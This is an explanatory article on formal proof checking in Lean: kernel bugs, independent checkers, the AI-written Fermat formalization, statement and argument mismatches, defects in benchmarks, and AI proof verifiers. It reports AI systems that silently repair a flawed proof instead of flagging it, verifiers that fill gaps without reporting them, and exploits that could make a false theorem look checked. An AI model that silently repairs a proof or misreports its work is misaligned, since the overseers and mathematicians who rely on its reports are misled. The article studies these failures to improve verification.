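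The bug was in the kernel's handling of inductive types, which authors define by listing the ways to build their members. For example, a tree might be a node together with a list of smaller trees. This definition is nested because trees occur inside another inductive type, the list. The kernel handles nesting by generating a simpler auxiliary definition. But this definition left out any parameter of an inductive type that its members' parts didn't mention, so the kernel never checked the expression the author had supplied for that parameter. A carefully chosen invalid expression could then lead to a proof of `False`.

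An author couldn't easily have done this by accident, because Lean's ordinary front end catches the invalid expression. An attacker has to use metaprogramming to send the definition directly to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming, but de Moura replied that an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files by hand, so the kernel has to reject invalid definitions itself.

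The developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report and released it the same day. According to the release notes for Lean 4.32.2, the bug also worked against comparator, the tool the manual recommends for suspicious proofs. This was serious because an overseer could have followed the recommended procedure and still accepted a false theorem.

### Using several checkers

Lean can export a finished proof for a separate program to check. The main one is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, Rust. Kumar's file also got past a week-old version of nanoda, because it combined the official kernel's bug with a separate one in nanoda. Nanoda checked the expression that the official kernel had skipped, but it failed to verify a name in another kind of expression. Nanoda's developers had already fixed that bug, so the current version would have rejected the file.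 Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but he couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he doesn't know of any case where an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had let through. He compares storing whole proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car that breaks down when the first one does. He also thinks that systems like Lean put too much into their kernels.

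De Moura's postmortem, which appeared two days later, has some evidence against this. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in the official kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* documents another 2026 bug that let the kernel treat two different expressions as equal. Checkers that independently constructed the relevant rule rejected the example. These cases show that the checkers often fail in different places. They came from people looking for bugs, though, so they aren't evidence that a second checker has ever exposed a false theorem somebody was relying on.

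Checkers that share a design can share a bug. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents Lean4lean as the first complete alternative to the official Lean 4 kernel. In July, Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its treatment of inductive types is ported from that kernel.

A more ambitious approach is to prove that a checker never accepts a false theorem. In October, de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude, closely supervised by Joachim Breitner, had written a checker called con-leche and a proof of its consistency. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory, with types as sets and terms as their elements. `False` corresponds to the empty set, so con-leche can't accept a term of that type.

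The argument is slightly circular because the official kernel checked this consistency proof. The proof also assumes that set theory is consistent, and it doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program. To reduce the risk from compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to translate the checker into Rust and then proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to affect both languages in the same way to go unnoticed. The command `lake check --paranoid` runs a proof through the official kernel and four others, including both versions of con-leche.

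Breitner reports that he hasn't yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. So far, strong AI models have affected the kernel mainly by helping people find its bugs much faster.

### Rechecking Fermat's Last Theorem

The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which follows the argument of Wiles and Taylor, shows how much work it takes just to recheck a known proof. Claude agents wrote it over 11 days in August 2026, and the only Lean people contributed was the one-line statement of the theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code.

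The agents made mistakes along the way. On the last day, one of them found that it had approved a false lemma by wrongly cancelling a multiplication. Similarly, 2 × 1 and 2 × 4 both leave remainder 2 when divided by 6, but cancelling the 2s would lead to the false conclusion that 1 and 4 leave the same remainder. Another agent had objected to the lemma. If the error had gone unnoticed, the agents might have wasted time trying to prove the lemma, but they couldn't have used it in the finished proof.

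The agents' platform checked each theorem separately, assuming the ones it depended on. When the last one passed, a Claude agent told the team not to say the theorem had been formalized until after an independent recheck. The team recompiled all the theorems and then built them as a single project, which would have failed if the proof used `sorry` or any axiom beyond the standard three. Comparator confirmed the statement, and nanoda accepted every declaration.

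Anthropic also asked Buzzard to look at the code. He tried to compile it in a sandbox, since AI-written code could in theory delete his files, but his computer quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. The proof compiled on that machine.

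The code is public, so a sceptic can repeat the check without knowing any number theory or relying on Buzzard's result. However, this requires an unusually large computer. By Anthropic's figures, a clean build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 cores, or about 560 core-hours. Buzzard had to use a machine that the proof's author provided.

Much of this time presumably goes into running tactics and other preparation, because checking finished terms can be quick. Con-leche checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. But de Moura says the current method of exporting proofs to external checkers doesn't scale to the largest projects, one of which already has more than 50 million lines. People are least able to read these projects, so losing the second check would matter most there.

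A checked proof also needs maintenance. The team had to repair 5,672 of the Fermat proof's files (19%) individually when it moved the proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33. The old version is still a valid proof for anyone who keeps the old software.

### What formalizing costs

Until recently, people did nearly all of this work by hand. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture at about 20 work-years for 500,000 lines. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how software engineers volunteered a few free weekend hours to prove parts of the prime number theorem, before participants in a workshop finished the proof in five eight-hour days.

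AI systems now translate proofs into formal languages such as Lean, a task called autoformalization. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) said in September that people no longer need to write Lean code themselves, and that the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had "hardly caused a stir".

According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, that proof took about six billion output tokens (the word fragments a language model produces), or roughly 200,000 per theorem. At 50 dollars per million output tokens, the output alone would have cost about 300,000 dollars. Smaller results cost much less to formalize. Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions and took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

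The number of lines in a formal proof isn't a good measure of how much mathematics it contains. Hales reports that the company Math Inc. produced about 500,000 lines for a theorem about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, and later cut them to about 200,000. In the Fermat proof, about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are copies of declarations elsewhere in the project.

A computer-checked proof takes more work when its field lacks formal definitions. Mathlib has more than 100,000 definitions, but the agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem still had to build modular curves, Hecke algebras and much of the other machinery of modern number theory. In algebraic geometry, the Xena Project describes a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture that needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib just to state the conjecture. Mathlib lacks, for example, the cycle class map, which relates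 geometric shapes to the algebraic objects that the conjecture is about.

Mathlib still lacks most of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification of finite simple groups. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification, but stating what the theorem means takes about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. The Fermat proof doesn't have this problem, because its final statement involves only whole numbers and their powers. An unusual definition in the middle of the proof wouldn't change what the theorem means.

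### Certainty without understanding

Even a flawless computer check may not satisfy a mathematician. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that relying on Lean is basically an appeal to authority. He believes theorems that Lean has checked, but says he doesn't *know* that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

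Friedman borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis. A straight line can meet a circle in at most two points. A reader who tries to imagine a line that meets a circle in three points will fail, but will learn something about lines and circles by trying. Lean can confirm the theorem without giving the reader this experience.

The Fermat proof is an extreme case. When Anthropic asked Claude to assess it, Claude called it "not readable as mathematics". The team had published it without comments, and many of the names in it are machine-generated. Most of its major theorems are special cases, so other mathematicians couldn't cite them as the general results.

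Mathematicians already rely on experts to check proofs for them, and a certificate is better evidence than an expert's word because anyone with enough computing power can repeat the check. This answers the worry about trust, but someone who has only the certificate still can't explain why the theorem is true or adapt the method to another problem.

A formal proof can also help people study an argument. De Moura quotes Tao's account of a project that had formalized a theorem with the constant 12 when a new paper improved the constant to 11. The team changed the number in the main theorem and ran Lean again. About 90% of the code still worked, and the team could see from the errors which parts of the argument depended on the constant. To find those parts in a long written proof, they would have had to reread all of it.

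Anthropic doesn't think a formal proof should replace an explanation for human readers, and expects authors to publish both. A reader who knows the theorem is true can then concentrate on the ideas, as Yuen could when he came to the hurried step in OpenAI's proof about quantum games. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the explanation came three decades before the formal proof, but when an AI system proves a new theorem directly in Lean, somebody still has to write the explanation.

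## How can a checked proof prove something other than what was claimed?

Lean's kernel checks a formal proof against a formal statement, and either can differ from what the author wrote in prose. In a *statement mismatch*, the formal statement isn't the intended theorem, so Lean has checked a proof of something else. In an *argument mismatch*, the formal statement is right, but the formal proof reaches it by different reasoning. The theorem is then true, but Lean hasn't checked the written proof.

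Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example of an argument mismatch. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factorizes the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. At x = 0 this product is −1, but the expression is 1. The model instead used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid Lean proof. Someone who knew only that the Lean file compiled might conclude that the original proof was right.

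### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

A short example of a statement mismatch, adapted from the Xena Project, is:

```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, 3 ≤ k → x ^ k + y ^ k ≠ z ^ k
```

This attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the definition because it checks only that the statement is well-formed, not that it is true. Requiring x and y to be greater than 0 would fix the statement.

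Nobody can prove the false version, so anyone who tried would soon discover the mistake. But an AI system asked to prove or disprove it could give this answer:

```
example : ¬ FermatsLastTheorem :=
  fun h => h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

This is a valid proof, with no `sorry` and no unusual axioms. An overseer who looked only at the name would think that Lean had accepted a disproof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

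A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous, because nothing seems to go wrong. For example, a theorem that assumes both n > 3 and n < 3 is true whatever its conclusion, since no number satisfies both conditions. A wrong definition can have the same effect. In First Proof's June test, one rejected submission relied on an invented definition of "properly proximal". Lean would not have prevented this, because the system could have written the invented definition in Lean under the correct name and proved a theorem about it.

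### Statements that take thousands of lines

A mathematician who knows Lean can find the mistake in the Fermat example quickly. Checking a statement is much harder when it depends on definitions Mathlib doesn't have. The proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture comes with more than 10,000 extra lines. Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups is in a file that imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and a reader has to know which 5,600 or so of those lines contain the relevant definitions.

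Buzzard thinks that by far the strongest evidence for Axiom's statement is that the company's system proved it. This is good evidence against some errors. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on a list of several infinite families and 26 sporadic groups. If a definition accidentally described the wrong sporadic group, the right one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and the system couldn't have proved it.

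But the proof is no evidence that the list isn't too long. If the definition of one family accidentally included every group, the theorem would be true but trivial. Proving that every group on the list is simple would rule out that mistake, but not a family defined as "all finite simple groups", so a person still has to check the definitions.

### Code that covers part of a paper

Sometimes the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. Buzzard found this in about 38 (13%) of the 290 results with Lean code in OpenAI's October release. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Buzzard's impression is that the company published the papers before some of the formalizations were complete.

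One of these papers claims a full proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in the Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the full conjecture. Buzzard considers this an impressive achievement, but the rest still depends on the written proof.

Another example, from December, concerns the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere has the same smooth structure as the standard sphere. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), OpenAI's Lean proof gives one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. OpenAI also claims in the accompanying papers that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but the Lean proof doesn't cover that claim.

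A formal theorem can also assume something that the reader expects it to prove. *Expanders prevent Property (H)* (2026) discloses that its Lean code takes a published theorem by Osajda as a hypothesis of Corollary 3, so Lean has checked only that the corollary follows from that theorem. Readers have to look for such assumptions in the formal statement, because the command `#print axioms` lists axioms, not hypotheses.

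### Defects in Lean benchmarks

Developers test AI provers on benchmarks, which are collections of formally stated problems. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used benchmarks, including 13 variants with about 10,000 problems in total. Its automatic checkers reported 4,833 possible defects. In 398 cases they also produced a machine-checkable certificate, such as a counterexample to the statement. These figures don't give an error rate, because the variants share many problems and some of the other warnings are false alarms.

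Many of the checkers look for problems caused by Lean's conventions. Lean's functions must return a value for every input, so 2/0 is 0, and so is the real square root of −1. For natural numbers, 2 − 3 is also 0. The claim that (a − b) + b = a for all natural numbers therefore looks obvious but is false in Lean, since the left side is 3 when a is 2 and b is 3.

Other defects are already in the original problem. One problem is to find the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. It uses the substitution u = y − 2x and gives the solutions as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. But the substitution turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, so the stated solutions have x and u swapped, and even a faithful translation into Lean would be false. The Lean version also omits the definition of u, so u could be any whole number.

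It can be difficult to judge whether a defect matters. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticize a Lean version of a linear algebra exercise for omitting the assumption that a space has finite dimension, which they call essential. But the result is true without it, so the Lean version is stronger than the exercise. The exercise asks for a subspace that meets the null space of a linear map only at zero and has the same image under the map as the whole space. Any complement of the null space works, and the axiom of choice, which Lean's users normally assume, guarantees a complement in any dimension.

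Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that such defects can raise or lower the scores of AI provers. A statement that is too weak gives a system credit for an easier problem, and a false one makes a good system look worse than it is.

### The dispute over the Connes rigidity conjecture

One of OpenAI's ten August results disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026).

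The conjecture is about groups, which are collections of operations, such as symmetries, that one can combine and undo. Each group has a von Neumann algebra, which consists of operators built from the group's elements. Different groups can have the same algebra. For example, the two groups with four elements have the same algebra, even though applying any element twice returns to the start in one group, while the other has an element that must be applied four times.

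Connes conjectured that this can't happen to a group with two properties. The first, ICC, means that every element x except the identity has infinitely many conjugates gxg⁻¹, where g ranges over the group. The second, property (T), is a strong rigidity condition. Disproving the conjecture requires two different groups that have both properties and the same algebra. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, explains that OpenAI's basic pair of groups differs in much the same way as the two small ones. One has an element that takes four repetitions to return to the start, and the other doesn't.

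In September, a paper by Nielsen argued that the disproof was invalid. According to the abstract, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, Nielsen traced the construction through 37,000 lines of OpenAI's Lean code and found two independent reasons why it fails. Nielsen also formalized both objections in Lean, without `sorry`, and concluded that the conjecture was still open.

If OpenAI had proved that its groups are a counterexample and Nielsen had proved, using the same definitions, that they are not, Lean would have accepted a contradiction. That would require a kernel bug or a bad axiom. Without either, at least one of the formal statements doesn't mean what its author thinks. For example, Nielsen's theorems might be about slightly different groups, or OpenAI's definition of property (T) might be too weak. One could test this by importing both sets of theorems into one file and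 trying to derive `False`. If the attempt failed, the point where it got stuck would show where the definitions differ. A specialist might start with property (T), since OpenAI's *reasoning walkthroughs* describe a relative version of it as the critical part of the argument.

The case against the conjecture doesn't depend on OpenAI's groups alone. Zhou found a different counterexample with help from GPT-5.6 Sol and had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, before OpenAI announced its result. Zhou's two groups have the same components but combine them in different ways. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras* gives a third construction, using other groups. So even if Nielsen were right about OpenAI's groups, the conjecture would be open only if the other two constructions were also wrong.

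The constructions aren't completely independent, because Zhou says the first two use the same general principle to show that the algebras match. The formal evidence for Zhou's groups is also incomplete, since *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formal proofs, describes its version of Zhou's counterexample as conditional. Still, Zhou worked through the properties of the new groups in an ordinary written proof, and also describes OpenAI's groups as having both ICC and property (T). The encyclopedia MathWorld treats OpenAI's counterexample as valid. Nielsen's objection may have identified a real difference between two sets of Lean definitions, but it doesn't undo the refutation of the conjecture.

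### The written proof of the Navier–Stokes result

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of liquids and gases. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that a solution can become infinite in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to find the proof, and that formalizing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. Three days after the announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, said the problem had "apparently been settled".

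OpenAI's theorem concerns the Navier–Stokes problem with an outside force. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that most people who talk about the problem mean the version without one, which the theorem doesn't address.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the theorem is correct, but they object that the Lean proof doesn't follow OpenAI's written proof. They give two examples.

The first is a bound in Lemma 8.6. The lemma takes a smooth function F on a two-dimensional surface and solves an equation to get another function, φ. To bound the first m derivatives of φ, the written proof uses m + 4 derivatives of F, but the Lean proof uses m + 5.

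The Lean proof needs one more derivative than the written proof because the two add up a series differently. Both split F into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers *k*. Solving the equation can multiply the size of a wave by about 1 + |*k*|, which uses up one of the extra derivatives. The written proof has three left, so the terms of its series shrink like 1/|*k*|³. In two dimensions, that is fast enough for the sum to be finite. The number of pairs at distance about *r* from the origin grows like *r*, so the total behaves like the sum of *r*/*r*³ = 1/*r*², which is finite. The Lean proof instead uses terms that shrink like 1/|*k*|⁴.

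The written bound seems right, since the argument just given is standard, but Lean has checked only the weaker bound. This doesn't affect the theorem, because F is smooth and so has as many derivatives as either proof needs.

The second example is a bound on a pressure term, (10.19), which helps to show that two solutions are the same. The Lean proof uses different inequalities and gets a different bound, which also involves the gradient of the difference between the solutions. The Lean proof also shows that the quantity varies continuously, so its bound holds at every time, while the written bound holds only at almost every time.

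Bastounis and colleagues argue that the written proof needs the same refereeing as any other, because the Lean code doesn't verify it. They don't claim that the proof is wrong. OpenAI's own description of the code is compatible with their view, since the company says that the code formalizes the "results" in its papers but doesn't say that it uses the same arguments.

*Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* (Cole, 2026) reports that Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich audited publications from OpenAI and Axiom and 29 other AI-assisted proofs. In several cases, the method in the paper differed from the logic of the code. De Moura told Cole that misstating a problem is serious, but that he was less concerned about differences in the argument if the result still holds.

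De Moura's view makes sense for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. An argument mismatch matters more to a mathematician who cites the bound in Lemma 8.6 or tries to adapt the written method to another equation. It also matters if a company trains a model by rewarding it for a written proof whenever another system can turn that proof into a valid Lean proof. As the example of the wrong factorization shows, the second system may repair an error without mentioning it, and the company then rewards the first model for the flawed version.

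Even specialists may treat a formal proof as evidence for the written one. Yuen wrote that he presumed OpenAI's proof about quantum games was correct because there was supposedly a Lean formalization. The reported formalization was a good reason to believe the theorem, but a weaker reason to believe every step of the manuscript.

### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always translate mathematics faithfully. In their example, an author lists all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in n and nine or more other variables, then picks one. The author defines N as the smallest natural number n for which no natural-number values of the other variables make the polynomial zero. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

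The identity is trivial, but r exists only if N does. A simpler polynomial, x + y − n, shows the problem. For every n, it equals zero when x = n and y = 0, so N doesn't exist. But Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. In the Lean translation, N is therefore 0 and r is 1, and Lean accepts a proof of the identity even though the author's definitions give neither number a value.

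To be right every time, a translator would have to work out whether N exists. No program can do this for every polynomial on the list, for the following reasons:

1. For any computer program, there is a polynomial on the list that can equal zero for a given n exactly when the program eventually stops on input n. This follows from work on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asked for a general way to decide whether such equations have solutions.
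2. For this polynomial, N exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.
3. No algorithm can decide this for every program. It would still be impossible with a device that could tell whether any given program stops on any given input, roughly because there are infinitely many inputs to ask about.

Faithful translation gets harder without limit as the definitions get more complicated, which is why Bastounis and colleagues say, informally, that it is harder than any computational problem.

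However, this result rules out only a translator that handles every possible text, always gives an answer and is never wrong. It doesn't show that any particular statement is hard to translate. Similarly, no program can decide for every program whether it stops, but programmers often prove that a particular program does. Anyone can see that N doesn't exist for x + y − n, and anyone who knows Lean can check whether a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem excludes 0.

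A translator can also report uncertainty, or it can use `Nat.find`, a Lean function that returns the smallest number with a given property but requires a proof that one exists. The difficulty in the example is more mathematical than linguistic. A human referee of the original text would also have to ask whether N exists, and mathematicians normally settle that before using the number.

Tests on real texts show better how often translation goes wrong. In spring 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, a Lean user who examined one of the books. Meta had reported that 56% of that book's target statements were formalized, but McCarthy couldn't find a single one without a fatal error. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mostly with other AI systems.

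*Paper2Lean* (2026) had much better results with 20 research papers on optimization. Experts judged 473 of 494 formalized items (95.7%) to be faithful, which leaves about one unfaithful item per paper. If each paper had 25 items and errors were independent, only about a third of papers would have no unfaithful items (0.957²⁵ ≈ 0.33). Errors probably cluster, so the share may be higher.

### Ways to check a statement

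The simplest safeguard is to state theorems using definitions that experts have already reviewed, such as those in Mathlib. This works well for theorems like Fermat's Last Theorem, but for much of modern mathematics somebody has to write new definitions first.

Authors can test a new definition by proving facts that should follow from it. For example, the sporadic group M₁₁ has 7,920 elements, so a formal definition that gives a different number is wrong. Proving that a theorem's hypotheses hold in at least one case shows that they don't contradict each other. But a test can detect only the errors it is designed for. Two different simple groups have 20,160 elements, so counting elements wouldn't distinguish them. Choosing good tests takes the same knowledge of examples and counterexamples that helps specialists read written proofs. An AI system that misunderstands a concept may write tests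 that its own definition passes.

Two teams can also formalize a statement separately and prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. If only one team forgot that Lean's natural numbers include 0, the proof will fail. Once both teams have proved their theorems, they have to compare the definitions themselves, for example by proving that a group has property (T) under one definition exactly when it does under the other. Showing that one theorem holds if and only if the other does isn't enough at that point, because this is true of any two proven theorems, including 2 + 2 = 4 and Fermat's Last Theorem. Neither check will catch a mistake that both teams made, and such mistakes may be common if both used similar AI models.

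An AI system can also translate the Lean statement back into prose for comparison with the original. Bastounis and colleagues point out that someone has to check the second translation too. A system that recognizes a famous theorem might describe that theorem and overlook the error in the code, so it would be better to remove suggestive names first. Back-translation can help a specialist who doesn't know Lean, but it isn't independent evidence that the statement is right.

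Some papers now show readers what their Lean code covers. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) has a table that matches its statements to the formal ones and marks which are "as stated". It also notes that one Lean definition requires graphs of degree at least 7 instead of 5, which makes no difference because every random graph in the paper has a larger degree. *An Explicit Counterexample to Tsirelson's Problem via a Linear System Game* (2026) has a similar table. Reviewers can use these tables to see where to look, but somebody still has to check that the entries are accurate.

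*PaperFormalizer* (2026) links each hypothesis of a Lean theorem to the matching assumption in the paper being formalized and marks any that the paper leaves implicit, so that the paper's author can confirm the theorem's statement without reading the Lean proof. This should work well when the author understands the paper. If an AI system wrote the paper, a specialist would have to do this instead.

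Vechev's group built HumanLean to make formal proofs easier for people to compare with papers. It includes the assumptions and outside results that a proof relies on. The group formalized nine papers, and human reviewers found no mismatches. This is promising, but the sample is small. Even if 28% of papers had a mismatch, perfect reviewers would have about a 5% chance of finding none in nine. De Moura questioned whether another AI tool is the right solution. Vechev himself told Cole that there aren't enough human experts to check all the AI-written proofs.

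### How much the specialist still has to read

When a theorem has a formal proof, a specialist who only wants to know whether it is true can skip the proof and read the statement and its definitions. For Fermat's Last Theorem, that means reading one line on top of Mathlib instead of 13 million. For the classification of finite simple groups, it means reading about 5,600 lines. At a minute per line, that would take 93 hours, about ten times as long as Greiffenhagen's interviewees spent refereeing an average paper. But it has to be done only once, because later theorems can use the same definitions.

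A generalist who knows Lean can look for zeros, truncated subtraction and contradictory hypotheses, but only someone who knows the field would notice that a definition of "properly proximal" describes the wrong property. Few people know both a narrow field and Lean, so a specialist may need to work with a Lean expert who can explain what each definition means.

A formal proof saves much less work for someone who wants to rely on the written argument. A mathematician who hopes to adapt OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof to the version without an outside force still has to check a 166-page report.

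## Can AI verifiers find the errors that people miss?

An AI verifier reads the written proof, so it works in fields that Mathlib doesn't cover and checks the argument that people will read. In a test on solutions from First Proof, one verifier found about two thirds of the errors that the referees had identified. Verifiers are weakest on claims about the literature. If a verifier makes the same mistake about what a theorem states as the system that wrote the proof, it will probably accept the error.

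### How AI verifiers read a proof

The simplest design gives one model the whole proof and asks whether it is correct. This takes little compute, but the model can miss a bad step in a fluent argument. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* describes a trial in which GPT-5 judged 48 proofs of two hard olympiad problems. All 48 were wrong, and GPT-5 accepted seven, so its accuracy was 85% even though every proof it accepted was flawed.

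Other verifiers check one step at a time. In the strict version, the model must write out the missing details of each step and may not substitute a different argument. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) shows why this rule is useful. It found that verifiers that accepted flawed proofs had often repeated the bad reasoning, or had supplied the missing step themselves without reporting a gap.

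A system can also collect many readings of the same proof. If it rejects a proof whenever any reading flags an error, it finds more errors but also raises more false alarms. For example, if each reading wrongly flags 5% of correct proofs, eight independent readings will reject 34% of them (1 − 0.95⁸). Some systems count votes instead.

Pseudo-formalization first rewrites the proof as self-contained blocks, each with its own list of assumptions, and then checks it. The rewritten proof is still in ordinary language.

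### Precision and recall

*Recall* is the share of real errors that a verifier finds. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are real errors:

recall = real errors found / all real errors

precision = correct flags / all flags

Both matter when a person has to read most of the flags. In this hypothetical example, two verifiers each check 1,000 proofs, 100 of which have a fatal error, and a specialist spends two hours on every flagged proof.

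| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed proofs flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Correct proofs flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| Precision | 33% | 77% |
| Specialist hours | 540 | 156 |
| Flawed proofs accepted | 10 | 40 |

Verifier A takes six hours of a specialist's time for each error found, compared with 2.6 hours for verifier B. An editor with few referees might have to choose B, but would then accept four times as many flawed proofs as with A.

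Precision also depends on how many of the proofs are flawed. If 500 of the 1,000 proofs had a fatal error, verifier A would flag 450 flawed proofs and 100 correct ones, and its precision would rise to 82% even though the verifier was no better. Precision measured on a test set of mostly flawed proofs is therefore a poor guide to how the verifier would do at a journal.

Recall is harder to measure because it requires knowing which errors the verifier missed. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 prove each of the 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements* three times. An AI judge compared the proofs with the classical ones, and a separate AI check looked for contradictions in the geometry, such as a point that would have to be in two places. Together they flagged 29 of the 1,395 proofs. Two of the researchers, who have mathematical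 training, upheld 26 of the flags, for a precision of 90%. The three false alarms were on proofs of Propositions 9.9 and 9.10, which concern square numbers. The judge had marked these proofs as incomplete because they didn't cover cubes, as the classical proofs do.

Overall recall is unknown because the researchers checked only 18 of the proofs that had passed. But the geometry check found 11 of the 26 confirmed errors after the judge had passed those proofs, so the judge alone found at most 15, or 58%. These were elementary proofs with a correct version available for comparison.

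### Pseudo-formalization

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) borrows two features of formal proofs, precise statements and independent parts, without using a formal language. Each block of a pseudo-formal proof has a list of premises, a conclusion and a proof of that conclusion. It also lists the other blocks it uses, and these links can't form a loop, since that would make the argument circular. A block can inherit assumptions, such as "in this section, S is a vector space", from the larger block that contains it.

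The procedure has five steps:

1. **Rewrite the proof.** A model divides it into propositions and lemmas and states the assumptions of each. The instructions forbid it to repair the argument or make any claim stronger.
2. **Compare the rewrite with the original.** In a separate call for each block, the model looks for claims that have become stronger or weaker and for arguments that have appeared or disappeared. It ignores whether the mathematics is right. If it finds a discrepancy, it rewrites the proof again, up to a total of three attempts.
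3. **Check each block.** The model sees the block, its inherited assumptions and the statements of the other blocks it uses. It takes those statements as true and decides whether the proof establishes the conclusion.
4. **Sort the objections.** A model called the calibrator reads all the reports, drops objections that are trivial or that result from the rewriting, and matches the rest to places in the original proof. The user can set how strict it should be.
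5. **Repeat and pool.** The system runs the procedure several times and keeps every error that any run reports.

In one olympiad proof, an early proposition shows that a set S can't contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later lemma treats this as meaning that all nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. Someone reading straight through could easily forget the proposition's exact wording by the time they reached the lemma. The pseudo-formal version put the two statements together, and the verifier found the error.

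Cutting a proof into pieces isn't enough by itself. On a set of 200 AI-written competition proofs, Barkallah and colleagues also tried checking the original steps one at a time, with the whole proof available each time. This method needed six runs, or about 56 model calls per proof, to find as many errors as an ordinary judge found in one call. Without the calibrator, the full system did worse than the ordinary judge. With eight runs, the full system and the ordinary judge each found around 90% of the wrong steps, but the full system raised 28% fewer false alarms.

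### Tests on research mathematics

For a harder test, Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 arXiv papers containing 109 errors that their authors had later reported, each in a particular lemma, proposition or theorem. With the small model GPT-5.4 mini, pseudo-formalization and the ordinary judge each missed roughly 40% of the errors even after eight runs, although pseudo-formalization found more of them and raised fewer other objections.

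The test counted an error as found if the verifier named the right place, even if its reason was wrong. But some of the alarms counted as false may have been real errors that the authors hadn't mentioned. The collection also contains only mistakes that somebody noticed and reported, so errors that only a few specialists can see are probably rarer in it than in the literature as a whole.

The other test used 16 solutions from First Proof's June batch, 13 flawed and three correct. The flawed ones contained 24 errors in total, which the referees had explained. This time the verifiers had to say correctly why each step was wrong as well as where the error was. They used GPT-5.5 and could search the web, but not GitHub or the First Proof website. They were instructed to look up definitions, check that the proof used cited results correctly, and try to find counterexamples.

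With a single run, the results were:

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Pseudo-formalization | 0.66 | 0.77 |

With 24 errors, this is the difference between finding about 13 and about 16. Stronger models have come out since, so current verifiers would probably find more.

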